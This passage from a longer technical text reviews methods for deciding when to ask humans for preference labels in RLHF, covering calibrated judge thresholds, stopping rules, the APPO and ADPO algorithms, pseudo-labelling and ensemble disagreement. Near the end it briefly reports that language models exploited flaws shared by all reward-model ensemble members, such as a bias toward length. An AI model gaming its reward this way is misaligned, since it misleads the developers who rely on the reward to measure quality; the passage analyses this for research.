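Neither a cost rule nor a budget guarantees a particular error rate. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) show how much error rates can vary under a fixed cut-off. They had the language model GPT-4o label three collections of texts and output a confidence level for each label, and they used expert labels wherever the model's uncertainty was 10% or more. In the finished datasets, 3.0% of the labels were wrong for political bias in news articles, 7.1% for misinformation and 10.1% for the stance of headlines on global warming. A 5% cut-off kept errors to about 1% or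 less, but experts had to label 97% of the misinformation texts.

Their alternative has experts label a small random sample, then uses it to find a threshold that will, with high probability, keep the error rate in the whole dataset below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, the method met the target on all three collections and saved between 14% and 28% of the expert labels. The limit applies to the whole dataset, and expert labels are assumed to be correct, so if the model labels half the texts, up to 10% of its own labels may be wrong.

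Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, instead limit the errors among the pairs that the model answers. Their predictor is a judge, meaning a language model that receives a prompt and two answers and says which is better. If its confidence is below a threshold λ, it abstains, and a developer could send the pair to a person. They guarantee that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

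where α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the calibration set, a random sample of pairs that people have labelled. With δ = 0.1, at most one calibration set in ten should produce a threshold that is too lenient. If several people have labelled a pair, their majority choice is the one that counts.

Choosing the threshold takes four steps:

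1. Run the judge on the calibration set, which has 500 pairs in the main experiments.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count the accepted pairs and the disagreements among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability δ or more.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

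Suppose α and δ are both 0.1. If a threshold accepts 100 pairs and the judge disagrees with people on 5 of them, the bound is 9.1% and the threshold passes. If a lower threshold accepts 200 pairs with 16 disagreements, the observed disagreement rate is 8%, but the bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails. A threshold needs at least 22 accepted pairs to pass, even if there are no disagreements among them.

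The proof assumes that the calibration pairs are independent and come from the same distribution as the pairs the judge will see later. Pairs chosen for their uncertainty would violate this assumption. The developer also cannot train the judge on the calibration set and keep the same threshold, because the judge would probably do better on those pairs than on new ones. The guarantee is an average over all accepted pairs, so a judge could meet a 90% target overall while doing much worse on medical questions, for example.

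To reduce computation, Jung and colleagues arrange three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small model, evaluates every pair first. The pairs on which it abstains go to GPT-3.5, and those on which GPT-3.5 also abstains go to GPT-4. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated only on the pairs on which the earlier judges abstained, and each gets a third of δ so that the guarantee covers the whole cascade.

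A test of the cascade on ChatArena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, used a target of 85% agreement and 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data.

| Method | Share of pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold of 85% confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 with the lowest threshold whose observed disagreement is below 15% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
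| Cascade with tested thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs when it judged every pair. Setting its threshold at 85% confidence almost never met the target because GPT-4 was overconfident. Choosing a threshold by its observed error met the target only about half the time, as expected with no margin for chance. The cascade met the target far more often while judging slightly more pairs, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the cascade's judgements. On a dataset of summaries with a target of 90%, the cascade judged 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits.

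Jung and colleagues also calibrated the thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The cascade still met the 85% target in 91.0% of splits, but it judged only 55.4% of pairs. This is encouraging for RLHF, where the model that writes the answers keeps changing. However, the shift was fairly mild, since the prompts and human labels came from the same collection.

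A less strict test lets the judge answer more pairs. In *SCOPE* (2026), by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, each correct judgement on the calibration set adds α points, each wrong one subtracts 1 − α, and a threshold passes if the total is at least 1. With α = 0.1, this test allows up to 9 errors in 100 accepted pairs, whereas Jung and colleagues' test allows only 5 when δ is also 0.1. But SCOPE's guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate on average over calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may give an error rate above the limit. Both methods work only for pairs, but *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to larger sets of answers.

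The pairs a model leaves for people tend to be hard for people too. When three to five annotators labelled each of 600 ChatArena pairs, an average of 90.2% chose the majority answer on pairs the cascade had judged, compared with 81.5% on pairs it had not. If the majority is right, the annotator error rate e is roughly 10% for the first group and 18% for the second. With an error cost of $5 and a label cost of $1, asking a person is worthwhile when the model's confidence is below 70% if e is 10%, but only when it is below 62% if e is 18%. Using a single average error rate for annotators therefore overstates the value of asking about difficult pairs.

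### Confidence from simulated annotators

The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, provided that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls, but a poor score makes the judge abstain on more pairs. Jung and colleagues compared three scores. The first is the probability the judge assigns to its chosen answer, and the second is a confidence figure the judge writes when asked for one. The third, simulated annotators, resembles an ensemble built by prompting. The judge sees the same pair five times, each time with example choices from a different human annotator, and its confidence is the average of the five probabilities for the favoured answer.

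Jung and colleagues compared three measures of confidence with GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers. The calibration error was 0.217 for the judge's own probability, 0.215 for its written confidence and 0.095 for simulated annotators. Correct judgements received higher confidence than wrong ones 64%, 55% and 72% of the time, respectively, where chance would give 50%.

Only part of this improvement came from imitating real people. With random example choices, the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the ranking measure was 71%. On summaries, random choices again produced most of the improvement in calibration but almost none in ranking. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging over varied prompts.

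Badshah and colleagues got a different result with two smaller judges from the Qwen family. On all three benchmarks, simulated annotators had a lower calibration error than the judge's own probability but were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A third method, which shows one judge the pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities, ranked better than both. Averaging reduces the effect of any bias towards the answer in first or second place. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the ranking measure for the larger judge was 60% with simulated annotators, 70% with its own probability and 78% with the two-order average. The two-order average takes two runs of the model instead of five. For smaller judges, at least, correcting a known bias in a single model can work better than adding simulated annotators.

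Simulated annotators also differ from a trained ensemble. All five use the same model, so they share any error in its weights. The confidence score is also the average of their probabilities, which hides how much they disagree. Five probabilities of 60% give a confidence of 60%, and so do three of 100% and two of 0%.

Extra simulated annotators improve the cascade only slightly. Going from one to five increased the share of ChatArena pairs it judged from 60.9% to 63.2%, but made it more than four times as expensive.

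### When to stop asking

A threshold determines whether to ask a human about a given pair, but a developer also has to decide when to stop collecting labels. The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. Another is to stop when accuracy on held-out labelled pairs stops rising, but measuring this reliably requires many pairs. At 80% accuracy, a test on 200 pairs has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so random variation can easily hide a gain of one point.

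A third rule compares the cost of the next query with its information gain. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, developed it for robots that learn a person's preferences from pairs of movements. At each step, the robot looks for the query Q with the highest value of

I(Q) − c(Q)

where I(Q) is the expected information gain in bits and c(Q) is the cost of asking, also in bits. If the highest value is negative, the robot stops. For instance, if a developer considers a bit of information worth $20 and a query costs $1, the robot should stop when no query is expected to provide at least 0.05 bits.

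This rule considers only the next query, but Bıyık and colleagues prove that looking further ahead would not change the decision, because earlier answers can only reduce how much information a later one is expected to add. If the best query available now has a net value of −0.02 bits, a series of ten queries can be worth at most −0.2 bits.

They tested the rule with simulated users on four tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets. They first set the cost so that the rule would stop at about the point where the learned preferences levelled off for 100 simulated users. With 100 new users, it stopped close to the point where the total of information minus cost was highest. A later paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports the same result for these tasks. The experiments show that a cost fitted to one group of users works for similar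 users, but not how to choose the cost when nobody knows where learning will level off.

This stopping rule and the cost rule can lead to different decisions. The stopping rule would not use another query on the two thank-you notes, but the cost rule without V would if a label costs less than the expected error it prevents.

The information gain is also only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. If a robot's model has no feature for the distance between its arm and a person's face, the robot may become certain about all the other features and stop asking without learning that people care about this one. The proof also assumes a fixed set of possible queries. In RLHF, the language model keeps writing new answers, and some of the new pairs may be worth asking about after the old ones are not. The system should therefore keep calculating the value of new pairs after it stops asking,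 and resume if one is worth asking about.

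## A threshold rule inside training: APPO and ADPO

A threshold can also operate during training, where each answer changes the model used to select the next query. The fullest worked example comes from Ji and colleagues, who developed two algorithms. Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO) applies the threshold to the width of a pair and has a proven bound on the number of queries. Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO), which they ran on language models, applies the threshold to the reward gap and trains on pseudo-labels when the gap is large.

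### One round of APPO

APPO addresses a contextual dueling bandit, a standard mathematical model of learning from comparisons. In each round, the learner receives a prompt, picks two candidate answers, and then decides whether to ask a person which is better. The reward is linear in known features, and the person's choice depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

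The learner should ask few questions and keep its regret low. Each round's regret is the best candidate's reward minus the reward of the learner's first answer. If the best candidate has a reward of 0.9 and the first answer has 0.7, the regret is 0.2. The second answer is used only for comparison, so its quality doesn't affect the regret.

Each round has five steps:

1. Estimate the feature weights from the human answers so far, using the logistic loss plus a small penalty on large weights.
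2. Draw the second answer at random from the candidates.
3. For every candidate, calculate an optimistic reward gap over the second answer. This is the estimated gap plus β times the width, with a cap of 1.
4. Take the candidate with the largest optimistic gap as the first answer.
5. Compare the width of this pair with the threshold Γ. If it is no larger than Γ, use the first answer without asking and leave everything else unchanged. If it is larger, draw a new first answer from the current policy (the learner's probabilities for choosing each candidate), ask a person about that pair, add the pair to the data and update the policy.

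The update multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(η × its optimistic gap), where η is a learning rate, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and Γ is 0.1. Candidate A has an estimated gap of 0.5 and a width of 0.1, so its optimistic gap is 0.7. Candidate B has an estimated gap of 0.3 and a width of 0.3, so its optimistic gap is 0.9. APPO picks B and queries a human because B's width exceeds Γ. After people have answered enough similar questions, B's width might fall to 0.08. If its estimated gap is still 0.3, its optimistic gap is 0.46, so APPO picks A and does not query, because A's width does not exceed Γ.

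### Why the queries run out

Every pair that triggers a query has a squared width above Γ². Labelling it then shrinks the width of similar pairs. A standard result, the elliptical potential lemma, limits how much squared width all the queried pairs can have in total. For n queries and d features,

nΓ² ≤ total squared width ≤ 2d log(1 + nL²/(λd))

where L limits the size of the features and λ is the constant from the width formula. The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only logarithmically, so n cannot grow forever. With B as a limit on the size of the true weights, Ji and colleagues derive

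n ≤ (16d/Γ²) log(3LB/Γ)

Ignoring the logarithm, the number of queries is therefore at most of order d/Γ². Halving Γ quadruples this bound, and the logarithm increases it slightly more.

The warmth example from the linear model shows the same pattern. After n labels on pairs that differ by one unit of warmth, the width of another such pair is 1/√(1 + n). The system therefore stops asking after 99 labels with Γ = 0.1 and after 399 with Γ = 0.05. A second feature, such as formality, would need the same number of additional labels.

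The regret bound depends on Δ, the smallest difference in reward between a best answer and an inferior one. In rounds without a query, APPO's answer is at most 2βΓ worse than the best one, with high probability. Ji and colleagues set Γ low enough to make 2βΓ smaller than Δ. If Δ is 0.05 and 2βΓ is 0.04, the chosen answer is at most 0.04 worse than the best, but every inferior answer is at least 0.05 worse. The chosen answer must therefore be one of the best, so its regret is zero. Only rounds with a query can add regret, and their number is limited.

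This requires Γ to be of order Δ/√d. Substituting this into d/Γ² gives a query bound of order d²/Δ². The total regret is of order d²/Δ, and neither quantity grows with the number of rounds. With Γ = 0, APPO would ask in every round, and its regret bound would grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

The printed algorithm leaves a gap in this argument. It tests the pair that contains the optimistic answer, then draws a new first answer and queries a different pair, which may be narrower than Γ. But the proof assumes that the queried pair is at least as wide as Γ. The query count does follow if the algorithm queries the same pair that passed the test.

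### What the guarantee assumes

The most demanding assumption is that Δ is positive and known, since the system uses it to set Γ. Ji and colleagues argue that a positive gap is realistic because people can't perceive very small differences in quality, so nearly equal answers can count as equally good. They note that the smallest gap in one widely used dataset is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If Δ is unknown, they suggest trying several values, but comparing those values would require labels that the bound doesn't include.

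The reward must also be linear in features the system already has, or a narrow width no longer guarantees an accurate prediction. The theory also assumes that prompts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that the probability of a choice always changes with the reward gap at no less than some minimum rate.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is too loose for planning a label budget. A language model with 7 billion parameters might supply d = 4,096 features. With Δ = 0.05, d²/Δ² is then about 6.7 billion before constants, while the dataset in the main experiment has 62,000 pairs. The bound is more useful for showing what the number of queries depends on. APPO's bound doesn't depend on the number of candidate answers, while the query bound for an earlier algorithm, AURORA, grew with the cube of that number. But APPO still has to calculate an optimistic gap for every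 candidate, which is impossible when the candidates are all the texts a language model could write.

### From width to reward gap

ADPO replaces the linear reward with the one that DPO calculates from the language model itself. It takes pairs from a fixed dataset in batches and applies this rule to each pair:

- if |g| ≤ γ, ask for a human label and train on it
- if |g| > γ, train on a pseudo-label that favours the item with the higher reward

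Here g is the reward gap under the current model and γ is the threshold. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, reversed the two inequalities. But in the same section, Ji and colleagues wrote that the model should use pseudo-labels when it is confident, and their results show more queries at higher thresholds, which is possible only if the system asks about small gaps. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025 gives the rule as above.

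The query bound relies on a label always reducing the width of its pair. ADPO uses the reward gap instead, which a label need not increase, so it could keep querying pairs like the two thank-you notes for as long as they arrived. ADPO also trains on pairs that no person has judged, whereas APPO changes nothing in rounds without a query. Ji and colleagues state that their theory doesn't apply to ADPO and leave its analysis to future work.

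Lin and colleagues' gradient-based width is closer to APPO's score. Their method also has the language model write new answers each round, so the pairs improve with the model, while ADPO uses the answers already in the dataset.

### The first experiment

Ji and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 pairs with stored labels, and revealed a label only when ADPO queried it. Those labels come from GPT-4 ratings, so the experiment didn't test how ADPO performs when human annotators are inconsistent.

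In the first version of the paper, Ji and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and a threshold of γ = 1.5. They evaluated the models on six benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande for commonsense reasoning; TruthfulQA for whether a model repeats common falsehoods; GSM8K for school mathematics; and MMLU for a wide range of subjects.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO, 62,000 labels | ADPO, 32,000 labels |
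|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 58.28 | 60.58 | 61.26 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.36 | 41.88 | 45.52 |
| HellaSwag | 80.72 | 82.34 | 83.21 |
| Winogrande | 76.40 | 77.19 | 76.64 |
| GSM8K | 27.90 | 29.72 | 28.51 |
| MMLU | 60.10 | 60.22 | 58.89 |
| Average | 57.29 | 58.66 | 59.01 |

ADPO averaged 0.35 points higher than DPO with about half the labels, but that lead came entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 0.31 points lower.

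Ordinary DPO also performed almost as well with half the labels. A checkpoint of the DPO run after 35,700 labels averaged 58.60, only 0.06 points below the final model. DPO doesn't select its pairs, so this checkpoint is roughly what random selection would achieve with that many labels, although it hadn't completed the planned training schedule. ADPO scored 0.41 points higher than the checkpoint. This small gain at a similar number of labels is the fairer measure of ADPO's contribution, since DPO gained almost nothing from the remaining labels.

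### How the threshold changes the result

Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with other thresholds. The last column below gives the average over ARC, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, the only three of the six benchmarks that remain in the published version.

| Threshold γ | Labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.41 | 20.39 | 58.12 | 64.26 |
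| 1.3 | 24,000 | 47.56 | 24.41 | 58.59 | 64.16 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 59.01 | 63.33 |
| 1.8 | 43,000 | 43.20 | 29.26 | 58.80 | 62.08 |

As the threshold falls, ADPO uses fewer labels and more pseudo-labels. Its TruthfulQA score rises, but its score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, falls sharply. At thresholds of 1.0 and 1.3, the GSM8K score is lower than the 27.90 the model had before any preference training. The best threshold therefore depends on which benchmarks are averaged. A threshold of 1.5 gives the highest average over six benchmarks, while 1.0 gives the highest over three.

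The cause of the fall on GSM8K is unclear. Ji and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain the results on the three benchmarks where ADPO trailed DPO, since DPO's partial checkpoint also did better on them than its final model. They also observed unstable training on some of these benchmarks. Wrong pseudo-labels on mathematics problems could be another cause, but the paper doesn't report pseudo-label accuracy by subject.

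### The published experiment

For the published version, Ji and colleagues trained all the model's weights and lowered the threshold to 1.3, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 79%. ADPO then needed only 16,000 labels. They also added two selection methods as baselines. Muldrew and colleagues' method selects pairs with a large reward gap for labeling. AE-DPO, by Mehta and colleagues, measures how much the model's log-probabilities vary when dropout switches off random parts of the network.

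| Method | Labels | Average of three benchmarks | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62,000 | 62.80 | 7.41 | 13.57% |
| Muldrew and colleagues | 30,000 | 62.89 | 6.80 | 10.08% |
| AE-DPO | 28,000 | 63.28 | 6.64 | 11.89% |
| ADPO | 16,000 | 65.88 | 7.20 | 12.67% |

About three quarters of ADPO's lead over DPO on the three benchmarks again came from TruthfulQA. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 models judge answer quality, ADPO was slightly worse than DPO but better than the other two selection methods. These two tests are closer to what preference training is for, and they support only the conclusion that ADPO came close to DPO with about a quarter of the labels.

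A second experiment used a Zephyr model built on Google's Gemma, a smaller dataset of 6,751 pairs and a threshold of 1.5. ADPO used 3,652 labels and scored 67.24 on the three benchmarks, compared with 64.67 for DPO. On MT-Bench, ADPO scored 6.51 and DPO scored 5.72.

Ji and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.2 to 4.0 on the first model, which changed the number of labels from 3,200 to 58,000. With fewer than 6,000 labels, ADPO matched DPO on the three benchmarks they tested. They conclude that ADPO isn't very sensitive to the threshold, but they didn't include GSM8K, the benchmark most sensitive to it in the first experiment.

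None of the experiments included an ensemble of separately trained predictors. AE-DPO is the nearest substitute, because each dropout pattern gives a slightly different version of the model, but all the versions come from a single training run. AE-DPO also doesn't use pseudo-labels, so its lower scores don't show that variance is a worse guide to querying than the reward gap.

### What the pseudo-labels contribute

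Ji and colleagues tested a version of ADPO that ignores confident pairs instead of pseudo-labelling them. With the same threshold of 1.3, it used 34,000 labels and averaged 62.90 on the three benchmarks, almost the same as DPO's 62.80. Full ADPO averaged 65.88 with 16,000 labels. Selecting pairs by reward gap saved labels but barely changed the scores, and the improvement came from adding pseudo-labels. To test how much the choice of questions matters, one could ask about 16,000 pairs chosen at random, pseudo-label the confident ones among the rest, and compare the scores with ADPO's.

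The pseudo-labels also account for much of the reduction in human labels. At a gap of 1.3, a label for the favoured item widens the gap with a strength of 0.21, and a label for the other item narrows it with a strength of 0.79. If the prediction is calibrated, humans choose the favoured item 79% of the time and the other item 21% of the time, so the two effects cancel on average. A pseudo-label always widens the gap, so more pairs pass the threshold and fewer need human labels.

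The DPO reward compares the current model with its starting point, so the reward gap between the two responses in every pair is zero at first, and ADPO queries every pair. In the training record, it pseudo-labeled just 24 of the 3,200 pairs in the first 50 steps. It queried 85% of pairs over the first 100 steps, but only 17% between steps 750 and 950.

The predictor's accuracy on the pairs it labelled itself fell from 85% after 100 steps to 76% after 950, by which point it had produced 43,904 pseudo-labels. Some decline is natural, because harder pairs pass the threshold as the gaps widen. But every pair above the threshold had a predicted preference of more than 79%, so an accuracy of 76% means the predictor was overconfident. By the end, ADPO had trained on more than 10,000 wrong pseudo-labels, alongside about 16,000 labels from the dataset.

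### Stricter pseudo-labels in robot control

Before ADPO, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) used a confidence threshold for pseudo-labels to train simulated robots from comparisons of short clips. A robot in training produces an almost unlimited supply of clips, so unlabeled pairs are plentiful. The system requests labels for pairs on which three reward models disagree. It also draws other pairs at random and pseudo-labels those with a predicted preference above a threshold τ. The reward models then train on both kinds of label, and on slightly shortened or shifted clips, which should keep the same preference.

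On a window-opening task, SURF needed 400 queries to match a robot trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500. On a walking task with 100 queries, pseudo-labels alone improved PEBBLE, and adding the altered clips improved it further. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 queries.

Park and colleagues set τ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, which corresponds to reward gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, far above ADPO's 1.3. On the walking task, results were similar for thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 but worse at 0.95. They warn that wrong pseudo-labels can seriously harm learning. Their experiments were a favourable case because they replaced the human annotator with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With human annotators, who often disagree, an accurate predictor would reach 99% confidence on far fewer pairs.

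SURF can use a strict threshold because it leaves out pairs that are neither worth asking about nor certain enough to pseudo-label. ADPO uses one threshold for both decisions, so it pseudo-labels every pair it doesn't ask about. Raising the threshold makes those labels more reliable but also increases the number of queries. With two thresholds, a system could control these effects separately. For example, it could ask about pairs with gaps below 0.5, pseudo-label those with gaps above 4.6 and ignore the rest. It would lose some training data but could keep the numbers of queries and wrong pseudo-labels low.

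### When the predictor learns its own mistakes

Training on wrong pseudo-labels is the main risk of this approach, as the collapse in Wang and colleagues' experiments showed. For example, a predictor that wrongly rewards length can reinforce that error by training on its own pseudo-labels.

*ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on training with a mixture of true labels and pseudo-labels, stresses that the errors in pseudo-labels are systematic. Random errors would tend to cancel as the dataset grew, but a consistent preference for longer responses remains however many pseudo-labels the system adds. Correcting it takes evidence from outside the model. ADPO gets such evidence from its queries, but only on pairs with small gaps, where confident mistakes don't appear. *ABC-Align* also cites a result by Mani and colleagues that a common method of combining the two kinds of label can be worse than using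 the true labels alone if the pseudo-labels correlate too weakly with them.

The timing of the first pseudo-labels also matters. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for choosing pseudo-labels with a reward threshold, but the justification assumes that good and bad answers have clearly different rewards, which happens only after the model has learned properly. ADPO starts using pseudo-labels within its first 50 steps, which may be too early for this assumption to hold.

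*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning the preferences of individual users, adds several safeguards. Its first round of training uses only human labels. It also uses only human labels to fit the step that converts rewards into confidence, so the model's own predictions can't make it look better calibrated than it is. After each round, it replaces all the pseudo-labels and restarts the reward model from random weights. This keeps the model from carrying an early mistake forward in its weights, though the mistake can survive in the new pseudo-labels, which the old model produces. ADPO has none of these safeguards, but it makes a single pass through the dataset, so it trains on each wrong pseudo-label only once.

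## How an ensemble measures disagreement

A predictor that trains on its own pseudo-labels can't detect its confident errors. An ensemble provides a partial check, because an error that one predictor learned by chance is unlikely to appear in all the others. If separately trained predictors give different probabilities for the same pair, at most one of them can be right, and a human label would help correct the rest.

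### The method step by step

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players from people's choices between two video clips, each one to two seconds long. They chose the clips as follows:

1. For each of three predictors, draw a sample of the labelled pairs at random with replacement. The sample is as large as the original set, but it contains some pairs more than once and omits others.
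2. Train each predictor on its own sample. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one, except that it assumes people answer at random 10% of the time.
3. Draw ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as people will label.
4. Use each predictor to calculate which clip in each pair people will prefer.
5. Send people the tenth of the pairs on which the three predictions have the highest variance.

Each sample omits about 37% of the labelled pairs, so any two predictors learn from noticeably different data. The same three predictors' scores are also put on a common scale and averaged to give the reward for training the robot or game player.

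Christiano and colleagues called the variance a "crude approximation" and wrote that queries should ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information they provide. Variance and expected value can differ a lot. For example, three predictors may disagree about which of two falls is worse, but the answer is of little use to a robot that has already learned to stay upright.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asks for preferences on pairs that combine high uncertainty with high predicted reward. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, the full system had an average success rate of 76.1% over training, compared with 69.3% without this selection rule. The rule also did better than selection by disagreement alone on the harder tasks where the paper compared the two directly.

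### Two formulas for the variance

The variance in step 5 has two possible meanings. If there are K predictors and predictor k gives the first item a probability pₖ, the variance of the probabilities is

(1/K) Σ (pₖ − p̄)²

where p̄ is their average. The alternative is to count each predictor's favoured item as one vote. If a share q of the predictors favours the first item, the variance of the votes is

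q(1 − q)

Christiano and colleagues' description of the disagreement score fits two formulas. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) attributes to them the variance of the predictors' votes, while *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) interprets the score as the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. The standard deviation is more practical with three predictors, because their votes can only be unanimous, with a variance of 0, or split two to one, with a variance of 0.22. If a tenth of the candidate pairs are to be sent to the human and more than a tenth produce a split, the vote formula can't determine which of the split pairs to send.

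The two formulas can order pairs quite differently, as five predictors and three invented pairs show:

| Pair | Five probabilities for the first item | Variance of probabilities | Variance of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thank-you notes | 46%, 48%, 52%, 52%, 52% | 0.0006 | 0.24 |
| Two summaries of a court ruling | 55%, 65%, 75%, 85%, 95% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Two translations of "kichwa" | 5%, 10%, 90%, 95%, 95% | 0.18 | 0.24 |

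When disagreement is measured by votes, the thank-you notes tie with the translations for first place, even though all five predictors agree that the notes are nearly equal. The court summaries come last because every predictor favours the same one. When disagreement is measured by probabilities, the translations come first, the summaries second and the notes a distant third. The vote formula ignores the size of each preference, so a difference between 48% and 52% counts as much as one between 5% and 95%.

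A third option is the variance of the reward gaps. The open-source library imitation lets developers base the variance on rewards, probabilities or predictions. Gaps can vary widely even when the outcome is nearly certain. Three predictors with gaps of 4, 6 and 8 have a gap variance of 2.7, but all of them give the first item a probability of at least 98%. A system that ranks by gap variance could therefore request labels for pairs whose answers it can already predict.

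### An ablation with mixed results

Christiano and colleagues tested the selection rule by removing it, a type of experiment called an ablation. This variant kept the three predictors but chose pairs at random, so any difference from the full method came from the selection rule. A program replaced the human annotators and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. It provided 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

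In some tasks, selecting pairs by variance gave worse results than selecting them at random. Christiano and colleagues compared the two methods with learning curves for each task but didn't investigate why selecting by variance failed in those tasks. In a 2018 follow-up study, Ibarz and colleagues went back to choosing pairs at random.

Clarke's dissertation tested seven possible explanations, mostly with ensembles of five networks. The first task was CartPole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Clarke tried four selection scores, including the standard deviation of the probabilities, and none did significantly better than random selection. The reward model needed only about 30 labels to solve the task, and Clarke suggests that an ensemble trained on so few labels can't estimate its uncertainty well.

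The ensemble's estimates were still of some use. When Clarke added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 candidates, random selection needed many more labels because about half of its choices were copies. Selection by the ensemble's information gain was barely affected.

The results were better in a small grid world where the program had to reach a goal square and avoid a lava square. Selection by disagreement needed clearly fewer labels there than random selection. About 95% of the clips from random movement had a reward of zero, so most random pairs compared two clips with no reward. In an easier version without lava, 17% of clips reached the goal and selection by disagreement had no advantage, though Clarke ran that comparison only once.

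As with Lewis and Gale's news headlines, selection helped most where useful examples were rare. But if informative clips are so rare that none appear among the candidates in step 3, improving the score won't help.

Clarke also found that choosing ten pairs at a time worked worse than choosing one at a time, in both CartPole and the grid world. The ten pairs with the highest variance may all test the same gap in what the ensemble has learned. If the ensemble disagrees about Swahili, for example, all ten could be Swahili translations, when two or three labels might have been enough. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found that simple estimates of epistemic uncertainty also select redundant pairs in preference models for language.

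Distance scores avoid much of this redundancy, but an ensemble has to wait for the labels and retrain before its disagreement changes.

### Where the differences come from

Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty only if the predictors differ where data are missing. The variance formula does not ensure this, so the differences have to come from how the predictors are trained. They usually come from the random weights each predictor starts with, the sample of labels it trains on, and the order in which it processes them.

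The linear model of warmth and formality shows what each source of disagreement contributes. All 99 labelled pairs differed only in warmth. Suppose people chose the warmer note in 72 of them. Five predictors with different starting weights would all move towards the same figure, 73%. If they trained on different samples, their predictions would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. This is a fair estimate of the uncertainty that remains after 99 labels, and it would fall to about 0.45 points with 9,900 labels.

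Resampling the pairs or reordering the labels, however, doesn't make the predictors disagree about formality, because the two notes in each pair were equally formal. Training never changes the formality weight, so each predictor keeps the one it started with. If the five starting weights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the predicted preferences for a note that is one unit more formal are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Their variance is 0.08, about 40 times the variance for warmth, so the ensemble correctly chooses to ask about formality.

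Suppose all five predictors start with a formality weight of zero, or that training includes a penalty that pulls unused weights to zero. All five then give the more formal note a chance of exactly 50% of being preferred, so the variance is zero. The variance is slightly higher for warmth, which has 99 labels, than for formality, which has none. A developer who ranked pairs by this variance would keep requesting labels about warmth. One remedy is a penalty that pulls each predictor towards its own starting weights instead of towards zero.

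Training a neural network on labeled pairs also changes its predictions for unfamiliar pairs, in ways that depend on its starting weights. Networks that fit the labels equally well can therefore give very different predictions for other pairs. The order of the training data can also lead two networks to different solutions. In their experiments with small networks, Shin and colleagues found that different random starting weights were enough to produce diverse reward functions.

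This is harder with language models because the predictors usually start from the same pretrained model. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) suggests that this is why the members of one such ensemble were too similar. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares reward-model ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The first kind generalised better, but both did better than a single reward model.

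Even separate pretraining didn't make the errors independent. *Helping or Herding?* describes cases where language models exploited flaws that every member of the ensemble shared. For example, five predictors may all learn to reward length, even if they start with different weights. They will then disagree as little about a long answer with a false claim as they do about a pair they predict correctly.

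### Cheaper substitutes

A full ensemble of five predictors takes five training runs and five stored models. Methods that need less compute and storage share part of the network between members, so the members can disagree only through the part they don't share.

Ensemble members share the most when only their output heads are separate. One network turns each item into a list of features, and several small output layers turn those features into scores. Each output layer has its own starting weights and perhaps its own sample of labels. This preserves the kind of disagreement in the formality example with almost no extra computation, but the heads can't disagree about anything the shared features don't capture.

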